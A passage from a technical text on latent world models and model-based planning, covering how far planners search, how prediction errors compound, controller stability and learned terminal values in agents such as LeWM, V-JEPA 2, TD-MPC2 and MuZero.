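To use LeWM, the builder supplies an image of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g. The planner looks for actions that minimize ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the goal and the predicted state at the end of the plan. Setting a goal does not change the world model. The planner searches five steps ahead by sampling, much as TD-MPC2 does, and each step covers five steps of the environment. Planning takes under a second, and the agent carries out the whole plan before observing again.

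With goals 25 environment steps away, LeWM reached 96% success on Push-T, against 78% for PLDM. Zu and colleagues repeated the test with three training runs and got 90%. They also got 91% on TwoRoom, where a dot must pass through a door into another room, and 66.5% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Random actions succeeded in 43.6% of the cube trials, which makes the 66.5% less impressive.

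V-JEPA 2 applies the approach to real robots in two stages. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their latent states. The videos contained no record of actions. The team then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. The recordings included failures, and the team used no task or success labels.

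The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. The planner searched one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 cm, and replanned after each action. For comparison, the team also tested Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
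| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Planning each action took 16 seconds with the model that predicts latent states. With Cosmos, which generates video, it took four minutes even with a tenth as many candidate plans, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task. These results favour latent prediction, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

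A one-action search can complete a pick-and-place task only because people divided the task into stages. The team supplied one goal image of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, and the program switched goals after a fixed number of steps. The newer *RoboJEPA* (2026) plans from a single image of the final goal. Its success rate on real robots rises with model size and generally falls as tasks get more complex.

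### Why one-step training gives poor long predictions

During one-step training, the predictor always starts from the encoding of a real image. During planning, only the first prediction does, and each later one starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds one unit of new error, the total is about 7 units after five steps and 187 after twenty. The one-step loss measures only the first unit.

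Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so a model can achieve a low loss by predicting that almost nothing changes. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model learns local changes of appearance and little about how situations develop. Their alternative, VLWM, takes the present latent state and the next k actions, and directly predicts the state after all k. Training starts with k = 1 and gradually increases to k = 5, which covers 25 environment steps. The planner can then make one prediction with k = 5 instead of five with k = 1.

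Du and colleagues compared VLWM with LeWM on goals up to 100 environment steps away in the recordings. At 100 steps, VLWM succeeded 68% of the time on TwoRoom, compared with 36% for LeWM. The rates were 50% and 42% on the cube task, and 12% and 8% on Push-T. These figures take the best result from three kinds of planner, which use jumps of fixed, random, or decreasing length. The team chose the best planner separately for each task and distance, after seeing the results. VLWM's advantage on TwoRoom does not depend on this choice, since even the weakest setting reached 52%. But the setting that scored 68% on TwoRoom scored only 4% on Push-T at the same distance, half of LeWM's rate.

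Prediction error is only one reason for the remaining failures. Each trial allowed 50 environment steps, so the agent could reach a goal 100 steps away only by taking a faster route than the recorded one. The search also covered only 25 steps.

Longer-range training seems to matter less for nearby goals. Zu and colleagues trained LeWM with an added loss on predictions two to five steps ahead and kept the standard goals. The success rate changed by less than five points on each of five tasks, and fell on three.

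### Checks before planning

A builder can measure the prediction horizon before connecting a planner. Using recordings that the model has not trained on, the builder encodes one image, feeds in the recorded actions, and compares the prediction after k steps with the encoding of the image recorded at that step. Plotting the error against k shows how quickly the predictions deteriorate. The plot needs two reference levels. The first is the error from assuming that nothing changes, which a useful model has to beat. The second is the typical distance between the latent states of two unrelated images, without which a collapsed model would look perfect because its error is zero at every k.

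A low average error can hide a failure to predict one important detail. Maes and colleagues turned LeWM's predictions for the cube task back into images, using a decoder trained only for this purpose. The scene layout and the cube's movement stayed accurate, but the gripper's orientation became inaccurate at longer horizons. Builders can also test the planning cost directly by varying one action. In such a test of V-JEPA 2-AC, reaching the goal took a 10 cm movement, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. Replanning after every movement can correct this error.

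*Probes* test what the latent state retains. The builder freezes the encoder and fits a simple model, often a weighted sum, to recover a known physical quantity from the latent state. On the cube task, probes of LeWM's latent states recovered the block's position almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but hardly recovered its rotation about the vertical axis, with a correlation of 0.06. A planner that measures distance between these latent states would have little basis for turning the block to a required angle.

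A probe can also reveal damage that doesn't show up in success rates. When Zu and colleagues added their longer-range loss, the share of variation in the gripper's position that a probe could recover rose from 84% to 98%, but the share for the block's horizontal position fell from 93% to 65%. Average success on the cube task still went up slightly.

Good probe results do not guarantee good planning. On TwoRoom, probes recovered the agent's position as accurately from LeWM's latent states as from PLDM's, yet LeWM planned worse. Maes and colleagues suspect the predictor or the planning procedure. Latent distance is another possible cause, since a probe can pick out the numbers that encode position, while the planner's cost weighs all 192 numbers in the latent state equally. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) note in *H-JEPA* that a useful cost in a maze should follow the length of the shortest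 path. A builder can check this by comparing the latent distances between states with the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

### What the recordings decide

The loss averages over the recordings, so whatever is rare in them contributes little to training. Maes and colleagues require their recordings to cover the ways the environment can change, but not to show skilled behaviour. V-JEPA 2-AC needed its 13 cm limit because larger movements were uncommon in its data. It was also sensitive to camera position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot clips lasted four seconds, so no loss on them can test a prediction about the following minute.

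Reward can still influence the model through the choice of recordings. The data for one of LeWM's test tasks, a two-joint arm, came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so that agent's reward determined which situations the training data covered. For a gear-assembly task, Zu and colleagues kept only recordings of successful assembly. Neither loss includes a reward, but a model trained only on successes has little chance to learn how attempts fail. An irrigation model has the same problem if its records come only from farms whose wells never ran dry.

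## Choosing how far the planner searches

Once a builder knows how far ahead the world model predicts accurately, they can choose the planning horizon H. A longer search can find plans whose benefits come late, but it takes more computation and relies on predictions that get less accurate with every step.

### Four ways to search

The four planners below can all use the same world model and the same score, written G here. They differ in how they select action sequences to try.

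*Random shooting* is the simplest search method. The planner draws N sequences of H actions from a fixed distribution, runs each through the world model, and carries out the first action of the best one. This works only for short plans. If a plan needs a good action at every step, and a fifth of the possible actions are good enough each time, one in 125 random three-step sequences succeeds, so 1,000 samples should contain about eight good plans. A random ten-step sequence has only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding.

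Like TD-MPC2's planner, the *cross-entropy method* (CEM) samples action sequences in rounds. It draws each action in the plan from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. In *HaM-World*, where H is normally 6, each round draws 128 sequences, keeps the 16 with the highest scores, and moves the means and spreads towards those of the 16. After six rounds, the agent carries out the final mean for the first action. A learned policy supplies the starting means and 32 noisy candidates per round. CEM needs far fewer samples than random shooting, but it can narrow its search around a mediocre plan before trying a better one elsewhere.

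*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) replaces the cut between winners and losers with a weighted average. Sequence j gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(Gⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(Gᵢ/τ),

and the new mean is the sum of all sequences multiplied by their weights. The temperature τ sets how strongly the average favours high scores. With τ = 1, three sequences that score 10, 9 and 5 get weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. A very small τ gives nearly all the weight to the best sequence, and a very large one gives a plain average. Averaging has a danger of its own. If some good sequences pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, their average may lead straight into it.

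In practice the two methods overlap. HaM-World's CEM planner weights its 16 top-scoring action sequences by score, and *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) lists settings for TD-MPC2's MPPI planner that keep the best 64 of 512 sequences. When retrained with MPPI, the HaM-World agent had a return of 166 instead of 184 on Cheetah Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, and 232 instead of 254 on Finger Spin, where a jointed finger keeps an object turning. This is weak evidence for CEM because each figure averages three training runs and the planner also affected what data the agent collected.

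*Gradient descent on actions* uses the fact that a neural world model is differentiable. The planner starts with one sequence, computes how G would change with a small change in each action, and adjusts them all:

a ← a + η ∂G/∂a,

where η is the step size. (With a cost instead of a reward, the sign reverses.) One pass forward and one pass back through the model give a direction for all H actions, where a sampling planner would need many trials. But the derivative for an early action is a product of up to H factors, one per step. If each factor is 1.1, the product over twenty steps is 6.7, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.12, so early actions get adjustments that are much too large or much too small. The same products arise in training. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory*, could train an ordinary network on sequences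 of only ten steps, because longer ones often made the gradients explode. Gradient planners can also stop at a plan that no small change improves, even when a very different plan would score higher.

### How computation grows with H

A sampling planner calls the world model once for each step of each sequence in each round. HaM-World evaluates 128 sequences of 6 steps in each of 6 rounds, which takes 4,608 calls per decision. Raising H from 6 to 20 increases this to 15,360 calls, 3.3 times as many, and the measured planning time rose by a factor of 3.2 to 4.6. More processors can evaluate more sequences at once, but most models have to compute the steps within a sequence in order, so a longer H delays the action even with more hardware.

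This linear growth assumes a fixed number of samples, which cover a smaller share of the possible plans as the horizon grows. With five possible actions per step, there are 125 three-step plans and about 95 trillion twenty-step plans. Exhaustive search is therefore possible only for very short horizons, and a sampling planner at H = 20 depends heavily on a good starting guess.

### How errors compound

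The earlier example of accumulating error multiplied the old error by 1.2 at each step and added one new unit. For a general bound, let eₖ be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps, with e₀ = 0. Suppose the model adds a new error of at most ε per step, and its predictions from two different states are at most L times as far apart as the states themselves. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

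Applying this H times gives

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is about 0.06 at H = 5 and 0.57 at H = 20, so four times as many steps allow more than nine times the error. At L = 1, the bound is εH. When L is below 1, the bound levels off at ε/(1 − L) as H grows, which is 0.1 for L = 0.9.

The planner compares plans by their total scores, which accumulate the errors from every step. If a state error of one unit changes the predicted reward by at most one unit, a plan's score can be off by up to 0.17 at H = 5 and 4.3 at H = 20. The chosen plan can fall short of the best one by twice that much, because its score may be too high while the best plan's score is too low.

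These are worst cases, and the errors measured in HaM-World grew more slowly. Between 3 and 20 predicted steps, a nearly sevenfold increase, the typical distance from the true latent state grew by a factor of 2.8 to 4 on four tasks. A planner can also tolerate errors that leave the order of the plans unchanged. In a test of this ordering, HaM-World and the team's own version of TD-MPC2 scored the same 64 action sequences from each of 600 simulated situations. HaM-World's top choice was actually the best sequence in 33% of cases and TD-MPC2's in 15%, compared with 1.6% for a random choice.

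Making L as small as possible can hurt planning, because a small L shrinks real differences between states along with errors. After enough steps, different plans lead to nearly the same predicted state, and the planner can no longer rank them. HaM-World gives this contraction as a reason for its design, which adds a bias borrowed from the physics of energy conservation to keep distinct states apart.

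The bound also assumes a correct starting state. If the encoder's latent state for the first image is off by e₀, the bound gains an extra term, Lᴴe₀. Park and colleagues study this case by training agents on clean images and testing them with changed colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Their method trains the world model so that a rollout from an altered image matches the latent states of the lightly altered images that followed. With H at 3, it raised TD-MPC2's average return under these changes from 599 to 778 on a set of control tasks, and from 40 to 132 on robot manipulation. An error in the starting state can therefore greatly reduce return even in a three-step search, and shortening H further would not have corrected that error.

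### Why trying more plans can make things worse

The error bound applies to any single plan, but a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score out of many. This favors plans whose scores are overestimated, a problem called *model exploitation*. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The winner's score will be about 2.5 units too high. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9 units too high.

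In practice, similar plans tend to have similar errors. That helps random shooting somewhat, but it can hurt CEM and gradient descent, which move towards high scores and so can follow a region of overestimates to its peak. A longer H makes the problem worse because the errors in the scores are larger and there are many more distinct plans that could be overestimated.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and video games. MuZero uses a learned model to search a tree of possible futures, and each *simulation* adds one state to the tree. In a small version of Pac-Man with unfamiliar mazes, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then dropped sharply. When they replaced the learned model with the exact game simulator, the decline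 didn't begin until 3,125 simulations, so errors in the model explain much of the early drop.

Model errors do not explain all of the decline, since it eventually came with a perfect model too. MuZero scores the end of each path with a learned terminal value, and a planner can exploit errors there as well. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by switching to breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level and ignores the learned policy. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator, because the search reached states that the policy would seldom have visited, where the value estimates were probably poor.

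### Less data, shorter planning

A model that has learned from few observations has larger errors, so it should support less foresight. Jiang and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2015, using the discount factor γ instead of H. In their setting, the builder measures performance with one discount factor, γ_eval, and may let the agent plan with a lower one, γ. The agent's model comes from n observed outcomes of each action in each state. Write h = 1/(1−γ) for the effective horizon of the planner and h_eval for that of the evaluation. With high probability, the loss compared with perfect planning is at most

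R_max · [(h_eval − h) + 2h²√(K/2n)],

where R_max is the largest possible reward and K grows slowly with the number of states, actions and policies that could turn out to be optimal.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the evaluation uses, and it shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from model errors, which rises with the square of h and falls as the data increase. If K were constant, the sum would be smallest at h = ¼√(2n/K), so four times as much data would double the best effective horizon, up to h_eval. K actually rises with γ, because more policies can be optimal at longer horizons, and this favours a somewhat shorter horizon.

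In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on small random environments, the loss first fell and then rose as γ increased, and the lowest point moved to a higher γ when the model had more data. They compare this to overfitting. A planner with a low γ has fewer policies to choose from, so it is less able to fit the noise in a small sample. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and gives no number for a neural world model, but a builder can still expect the best horizon to lengthen as recordings accumulate.

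### What happened when experimenters varied the horizon

The HaM-World sweep changed only the planner's search horizon, H, after training had finished. A 20-step search reduced the return on three of the four tasks, but on the fourth, Cartpole Swingup, the return was 4.8% higher than with the standard six steps. The table below shows losses relative to the best horizon rather than the standard one.

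Mondal and colleagues changed the model as well. They replaced the ordinary neural network in TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, with a linear latent model from *Koopman theory*, which describes a nonlinear system by linear rules in a larger space. Hamrick and colleagues varied the depth of MuZero's search tree during training and then measured the strength of the learned policy.

| Agent and task | When H changed | Horizons compared | Best | Result at the longest |
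|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaM-World, Cartpole Swingup | after training | up to 20 | 12 | 3% below the best |
| HaM-World, Cheetah Run | after training | up to 20 | 14 | 14% below the best |
| HaM-World, Reacher Easy | after training | up to 20 | 6 | 16% below the best |
| HaM-World, Finger Spin | after training | up to 20 | 6 | 86% below the best |
| TD-MPC, ordinary network | in training | 5 and 20 | 5 | unstable training, worse and more variable returns |
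| TD-MPC, Koopman model | in training | 20 only | – | better overall than the ordinary network at 5 |
| MuZero: Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban, Go | in training | 1, 2, 3, 5, unlimited | deeper, overall | gain over shallow trees |
| MuZero: small Pac-Man | in training | 1, 2, 3, 5, unlimited | shallower | loss |
| MuZero: Cheetah, Humanoid, Hero | in training | 1, 2, 3, 5, unlimited | no measurable effect | no measurable effect |

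Search depth made little difference to MuZero in most tasks. Even in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Go on a small board, a tree two steps deep was enough for reasonable performance.

Hamrick and colleagues also asked when planning helps, and found that search helped MuZero mainly by improving how the policy was trained. They set the score of a random policy at 0% and that of full MuZero at 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead during training and did not search at test time reached a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to compute what the policy should learn raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Doing both gave 90.3%. Search at test time supplied the remainder, but most of the eight tasks gained little from it. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. Even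 with the exact simulator in place of the learned model, extra simulations typically added only about two points.

### Why the results differ

Changing H after training isolates the planner's effect, because the world model, the learned values and the policy stay the same. But it also favours horizons close to the one used in training. HaM-World learned from sequences of eight steps, so a 20-step search relied on predictions much longer than any its training had corrected. The 86% loss on Finger Spin is therefore a good reason to be cautious about extending a finished agent's search, but it doesn't show that an agent trained for 20 steps would fail.

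Training with a different H changes much more. In TD-MPC2 and related methods, one setting determines both how far the planner searches and how many prediction steps the training loss covers. The planner also collects the training data, so changing the search changes the situations the model learns from. The ordinary network's poor performance at 20 steps in Mondal and colleagues' test may therefore have come entirely from unstable training rather than from the long search.

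The Koopman model avoids that instability because at each step it multiplies every coordinate of the latent state by a number slightly below 1 in magnitude and adds the effect of the action. This keeps L in the error bound below 1, so the errors level off and the gradients cannot explode. On recordings of an expert one-legged hopper, its error over 100 steps was 0.007, against 0.5 for the ordinary network. A recurrent network did equally well at 0.006, so a model doesn't have to be linear to predict accurately that far ahead. The planning comparison changed the model and the horizon together and didn't test the Koopman model with a short search. It therefore shows that a 20-step horizon can work, but not how much of the gain came from looking further ahead.

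When builders train a world model on fixed recordings, the planner collects no data, so its search horizon H affects neither the recordings nor the model. Builders can then choose the length of the predictions used in training separately from H, as Du and colleagues did with VLWM.

The effect of a longer search also depends on the task. Cartpole gained from one, plausibly because swinging up the pole requires first moving it away from the goal. Finger Spin did worse, which is harder to explain by average prediction error because Reacher Easy had a larger error at 20 steps and lost far less. The planner may have exploited a few plans that the model predicted badly. Or it may have sampled the possible plans too sparsely, since it still drew 128 sequences per round when the plans were more than three times as long. The sweep's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

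All of these agents also add a learned terminal value to the end of the search, so we can infer little from their results about a planner without one, such as the three-step planner that let the machine break down.

### A procedure for choosing H

1. *Set the limits.* Estimate the longest delay between an action and the outcome it has to influence. If the agent has no terminal value, H should cover that delay. In such an agent H is also the objective horizon, so a builder who has bounded the objective for safety should fix the maximum H now. Tuning on return alone will favour a longer H whenever more foresight earns more.

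2. *Test the ranking of plans.* Take situations that played no part in training, score the same set of action sequences with the model and with the simulator or real system, and compare the two orders for several lengths. A plot of prediction error is cheaper but less informative, because it includes errors that would not change the agent's choice.

3. *Vary H with the model fixed.* Try a range such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20, with the same starting situations and several separately trained models. Run the sweep once with a constant number of samples and once with more samples for longer plans. If the extra samples restore the return, poor coverage was the cause.

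4. *Look for exploitation.* Record the score that the model predicts for each chosen plan and the score that the same actions actually earn. A gap that widens as the planner tries more plans is a sign of exploitation. Where a simulator exists, use it in place of the world model at the longest horizons. A recovery points to prediction errors, and a continued loss points to the search method or the terminal value.

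5. *Retrain only if H affects training.* For agents that collect their own data by planning, train new versions at the two or three most promising horizons, since the best setting for a finished model may not be the best one to train with.

6. *Prefer the shortest H that performs about as well as the best.* On Cartpole, HaM-World scored 63.6 with twelve steps and 58.9 with six. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 3.8 between training runs, and the longer search takes about twice the computation. Six steps is a reasonable choice there until more runs confirm the gain. Repeat the sweep when the model has learned from substantially more data or the agent moves to a new environment.

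## Deciding what stands for the time beyond the search

Besides choosing H, a builder has to decide how the planner scores the time after its search ends. A planner that adds nothing to the score at that point treats all end states as equally good.

### Four assumptions about later time

In the table, r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards of the planned actions, and s_end is the predicted state after the last action.

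| What stands for later time | Score of a plan | Objective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H | H steps |
| A fixed constraint | the same sum, but only for plans whose s_end lies in a permitted region | H steps |
| A distance to a goal g | −d(s_end, g), sometimes added to the sum | H steps, or until arrival if d measures the remaining journey |
| A terminal value | the sum + γᴴV(s_end) | as far as V extends, usually without end |

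A constraint can account for what happens after the search ends without extending the objective's horizon. For example, an engineer might require every plan to leave a drone with enough charge to fly home. The planner doesn't compare different flights home, and it gets no reward for keeping more charge than the rule requires. But it will give up any amount of reward to satisfy the rule.

A distance to the goal can act as a terminal value even if it isn't called one. With LeWM's latent distance, the planner only optimizes for the scene to resemble the goal by step H. If d is instead the number of steps still needed to reach the goal, minimizing it means minimizing the whole travel time, most of which may lie beyond the search. The method in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (2023) learns a value function for goals from unlabelled data, which also gives the planner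 a long objective, even though no one writes a task reward for the data.

The name "k-step plan value" can also mislead, because the value includes rewards after the first k steps. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Plan Value Estimation*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2022) train a critic that takes the current state and a plan of k actions, and estimates the rewards from those actions and all the rewards that follow.

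### Why a short search can fail to settle

In control engineering, a controller is stable if it brings a system to its target and keeps it there. A controller that plans optimally over H steps can be unstable, because it replans before finishing any of its plans.

Suppose x is a machine's distance from its target, and x doubles at every step unless the controller pushes back with a force u, so that the next x is 2x + u. Each step costs x² + u², without discounting. The last push in a plan affects only the state after the plan, so a planner with no terminal term always sets it to zero. The other pushes follow from minimizing the sum:

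| Steps searched | Push | Next x | Total cost in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2x | infinite |
| 2 | −x | x | infinite |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4.333x² |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.238x² |
| unlimited | −1.618x | 0.382x | 4.236x² |

With H = 2, the controller includes only one later state in its objective, and the lowest-cost plan is to push just hard enough to stop x from growing. It makes the same choice at every step, so x never shrinks and the cost accumulates forever.

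One repair is a *terminal cost*, F(x) = px², added to the end of the plan. With a one-step search the next x is then 2x/(1 + p), which shrinks for any p above 1. For more complicated systems, engineers want a guarantee that doesn't require solving for the controller's behaviour. David Mayne and colleagues gave the standard account in a survey of 2000. The builder needs a simple backup controller whose every step satisfies

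F(next x) + cost of the step ≤ F(x).

After carrying out the first step of a plan, the controller could keep the rest and append one step of the backup controller. By the inequality, the cost of this patched plan is at most the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken, and the planner will find a plan at least as good. The cost of the best plan therefore falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. Since it can't fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero, and so must x.

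In the example, the inequality holds when p is at least about 4.236, which is the total cost in the last row of the table. The two numbers match because applying the inequality repeatedly shows that F(x) must be at least the cost of running the backup controller forever. A terminal cost that gives this guarantee is therefore a pessimistic estimate of all future cost, and it extends the objective as far as a learned value would.

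The other repair is a *terminal constraint*, such as requiring every plan to end at x = 0. A one-step search then pushes with −2x, at a cost of 5x², about 18% more than the optimum. If the machine's force is limited to 1, it needs four steps to bring x from 0.9 to 0, and a shorter search finds no permitted plan. The builder can relax the constraint by letting plans end anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, where a backup push of −1.618x stays within the force limit. Two steps are then enough from 0.9, but the guarantee again needs a terminal cost inside that range.

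### When a longer search is enough

A controller without either repair can still be stable if it searches far enough. Lars Grüne and co-workers derived conditions for this. In one of them, B is a number such that, from any state, the cheapest plan of any length costs at most B times the cheapest possible present step. A small B means that the controller can remove an error quickly and cheaply. The controller is stable if

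(B − 1)ᴴ < Bᴴ⁻².

This requires three steps for B = 2 and 44 for B = 10. In the example, B = 4.236, so the condition requires eleven steps, although the table shows that three are enough. The condition is therefore conservative, but it identifies tasks where bounding the objective barely worsens performance. In the example, the cost of a four-step search is only 0.05% higher than that of an unlimited one.

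No such B exists in the maintenance example. Running the unserviced machine costs nothing today, but every plan that reaches day 5 includes a service or a breakdown, and no multiple of zero is as large as the cost of either. In general, a short search works well when today's cost indicates later trouble.

Discounting alone can make the system unstable. With γ below 1/3, even the exact optimal controller for the example lets x grow without limit, because discounting gives later costs too little weight.

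### How errors in the value affect the planner

Reinforcement learning usually has to learn V from experience, so V contains errors. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, bound the resulting loss for a planner whose world model is exact. If V is wrong by at most ε in any state, the planner's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ).

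With γ = 0.99, this is 198ε for a one-step search, 65ε for three steps and 2.2ε for 64 steps. A longer search helps because the planner relies on V later, when γᴴ shrinks V's error more.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) points out that omitting the terminal value amounts to setting V = 0. The error in V can then be as large as the total discounted future reward, which is up to 100 times the largest reward if γ = 0.99. With an error that large, the bound on the loss exceeds the most the agent could ever earn until H reaches 110, so it guarantees nothing for shorter searches. The actual loss may be far smaller. Adding the same constant to V in every state would not change any choice, so the loss depends on how much later reward differs between the states a plan can reach. If those states all lead to similar futures, the builder can omit V and lose little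 reward.

Sikchi and colleagues add errors in the world model. Their bound on the loss is

2/(1 − γᴴ) · [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε_v], with C = ε_m · (R_max Σₜ tγᵗ + γᴴ H V_max),

where t runs from 0 to H − 1. Here ε_v is the largest error in V, and ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan. The model error ε_m is the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any outcome of one step. R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and value.

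Sikchi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. Compared with acting greedily on V, searching H steps makes the loss depend less on errors in V but also makes it depend on errors in the world model. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100. If the model error is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198 + 65ε_v for a three-step search, ignoring ε_p, and 198ε_v for acting greedily. Search therefore has the better guarantee when the error in V exceeds about 1.5. This compares two worst-case bounds, both of which are very loose.

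The formula is less useful for choosing H. If V_max takes its natural maximum, R_max/(1 − γ), H cancels out of the model term, leaving 2γR_max ε_m/(1 − γ)². Under the bound, a longer search then leaves the model term unchanged and only reduces the loss due to V. The losses measured at long horizons don't match this. One reason may be that the bound holds ε_p fixed, although longer plans are harder to search.

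The experiments show how much the quality of V matters. In one version of their agent, Sikchi and colleagues used a value that described the mixture of old policies in the stored data, and that version performed poorly. They also had to keep the planner's actions close to those of the policy used in training V, because learning could otherwise become unstable. When they rebuilt Lowrey and colleagues' method with a learned model instead of an exact simulator, it did much worse than their own agent, possibly because they could run too little search when training V. In a similar attempt reported in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, errors in the model corrupted the targets used to train V.

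### TD-MPC2 in detail

Hansen and colleagues combine a three-step search with a value that has no fixed end. Below, h is TD-MPC2's encoder, Q its value predictor and p its policy. Training takes short sequences from stored experience and minimizes

Σₜ λᵗ [20‖z′ₜ − h(s′ₜ)‖² + 0.1·CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + 0.1·CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ)].

The first term is a latent prediction loss like LeWM's, with z′ₜ as the prediction, but no gradient passes through the encoding of the actual next state. The other terms compare the predicted reward and value with their targets. They use the cross-entropy (CE), a loss for predicted probabilities, because the networks spread each prediction over 101 bins on a logarithmic scale. This binning keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating the loss. The factor λ = 0.5 gives each step half the weight of the one before.

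The target for the value is

qₜ = rₜ + γQ̄(z′ₜ, p(z′ₜ)),

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. To avoid overestimates, TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones in each target. The target contains just one real reward, but Q̄ already includes an estimate of the next reward, and so on. Information about a distant reward travels back one step at a time as training repeats. Once the estimates have settled, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the present value, although neither the search nor any training sequence spans anything like 100 steps.

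The planner uses Q as the terminal value in its three-step score. It evaluates 512 sequences per round, 24 of them proposed by the policy, and usually runs six rounds. Hansen and colleagues set γ according to task length, using 0.99 for the DMControl suite of simulated bodies. If the reward were the same at every step, the three searched steps would account for 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the discounted total, and the terminal value for the other 97%. The search would have to cover 69 steps to account for half. For the shorter tasks in the other three suites, γ is 0.95 and three steps would account for about 14%.

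These shares describe weight in the objective, not influence on a particular choice. Two plans may differ greatly in their first three rewards and hardly at all in what follows, in which case the first three rewards largely decide between them. Still, it would be wrong to call TD-MPC2 a three-step agent, because its objective also counts what happens after the third step.

TD-MPC2 used the same settings for all 104 tasks and beat three earlier methods on average in each of the four suites. It succeeded more than 60% of the time at picking up 74 different household objects, while the other methods failed to learn the task within the same budget. Each result averages only three training runs. Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once. The average score rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*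 ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control in the mid-2020s, but describes its reliability in deployment as an open problem. *HaM-World* reports average results 10.3% higher on six tasks and keeps the same kind of terminal value.

The planner can also exploit a value this influential. In one 80-task experiment, Hansen and colleagues penalized plans on which the value networks disagreed. A mild penalty raised the score from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1. Lowrey and colleagues instead give a bonus for disagreement, which sends the agent to unfamiliar states. This makes sense for an agent that can still collect data and correct its estimates.

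### What a short objective costs

A builder who wants the objective to end at H has to give up the learned terminal value and any distance or terminal cost that estimates the whole future. In TD-MPC2, deleting the last term of the planner's score would not be enough, because the policy that proposes some of the plans has learned to maximize Q. Hansen and colleagues describe no ablation that removes the terminal value, so we don't know how much performance the agent would lose.

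Sikchi and colleagues measured the effect of a terminal value in a similar agent by comparing it with a three-step planner that had none, on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The planner did poorly, which they attribute to its short horizon. The comparison may overstate the effect, because their agent also used a different search method with suggestions from a policy. In another test, where a simulated model car had to drift around a circle at a set speed, only the agents with a terminal value learned to drift.

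One of the agents in the car test used V to count reward over the whole future, but its limit on safety violations covered only the planned steps. A cautious builder might prefer to count reward only over the planned steps and limit safety violations over the whole future.

Lowrey and colleagues tested whether a simulated humanoid could stand up from the floor. With a short search and no terminal value, it quickly sat up but never found the movements that lead from sitting to standing. The planner used the exact simulator, so prediction errors can't explain the failure. Adding a learned terminal value improved performance at every search length they tried, and the humanoid learned to stand consistently. Even a 64-step search covers only about half a second of movement, but the humanoid still got up when the planner searched that far and scored plans by the learned value alone, without step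 rewards.

In Lowrey and colleagues' second task, a robot hand had to turn a cube to a target orientation that changed every 75 steps, and the planner did not know that the target would change. They report that the learned value came to favour states from which many possible next targets were within reach. Keeping options open improved performance on the cube, but Turner and colleagues describe the same tendency with their measure of power. The terminal value can therefore restore the incentive that a builder meant to remove by bounding the objective.

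Leaving out a learned value does less harm when progress shows up quickly in the reward. Lowrey and colleagues cite earlier work on simpler tasks in which a learned value contributed little, and the doubling-error example needed only three or four steps. For harder tasks, people can provide the guidance that the value would have given, as Assran and colleagues did by giving their robot arm an intermediate goal image for each stage. A fixed constraint on the end state can protect something specific, such as a battery's charge.

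A builder can also learn a value with a definite end. Let V₀ = 0 and train

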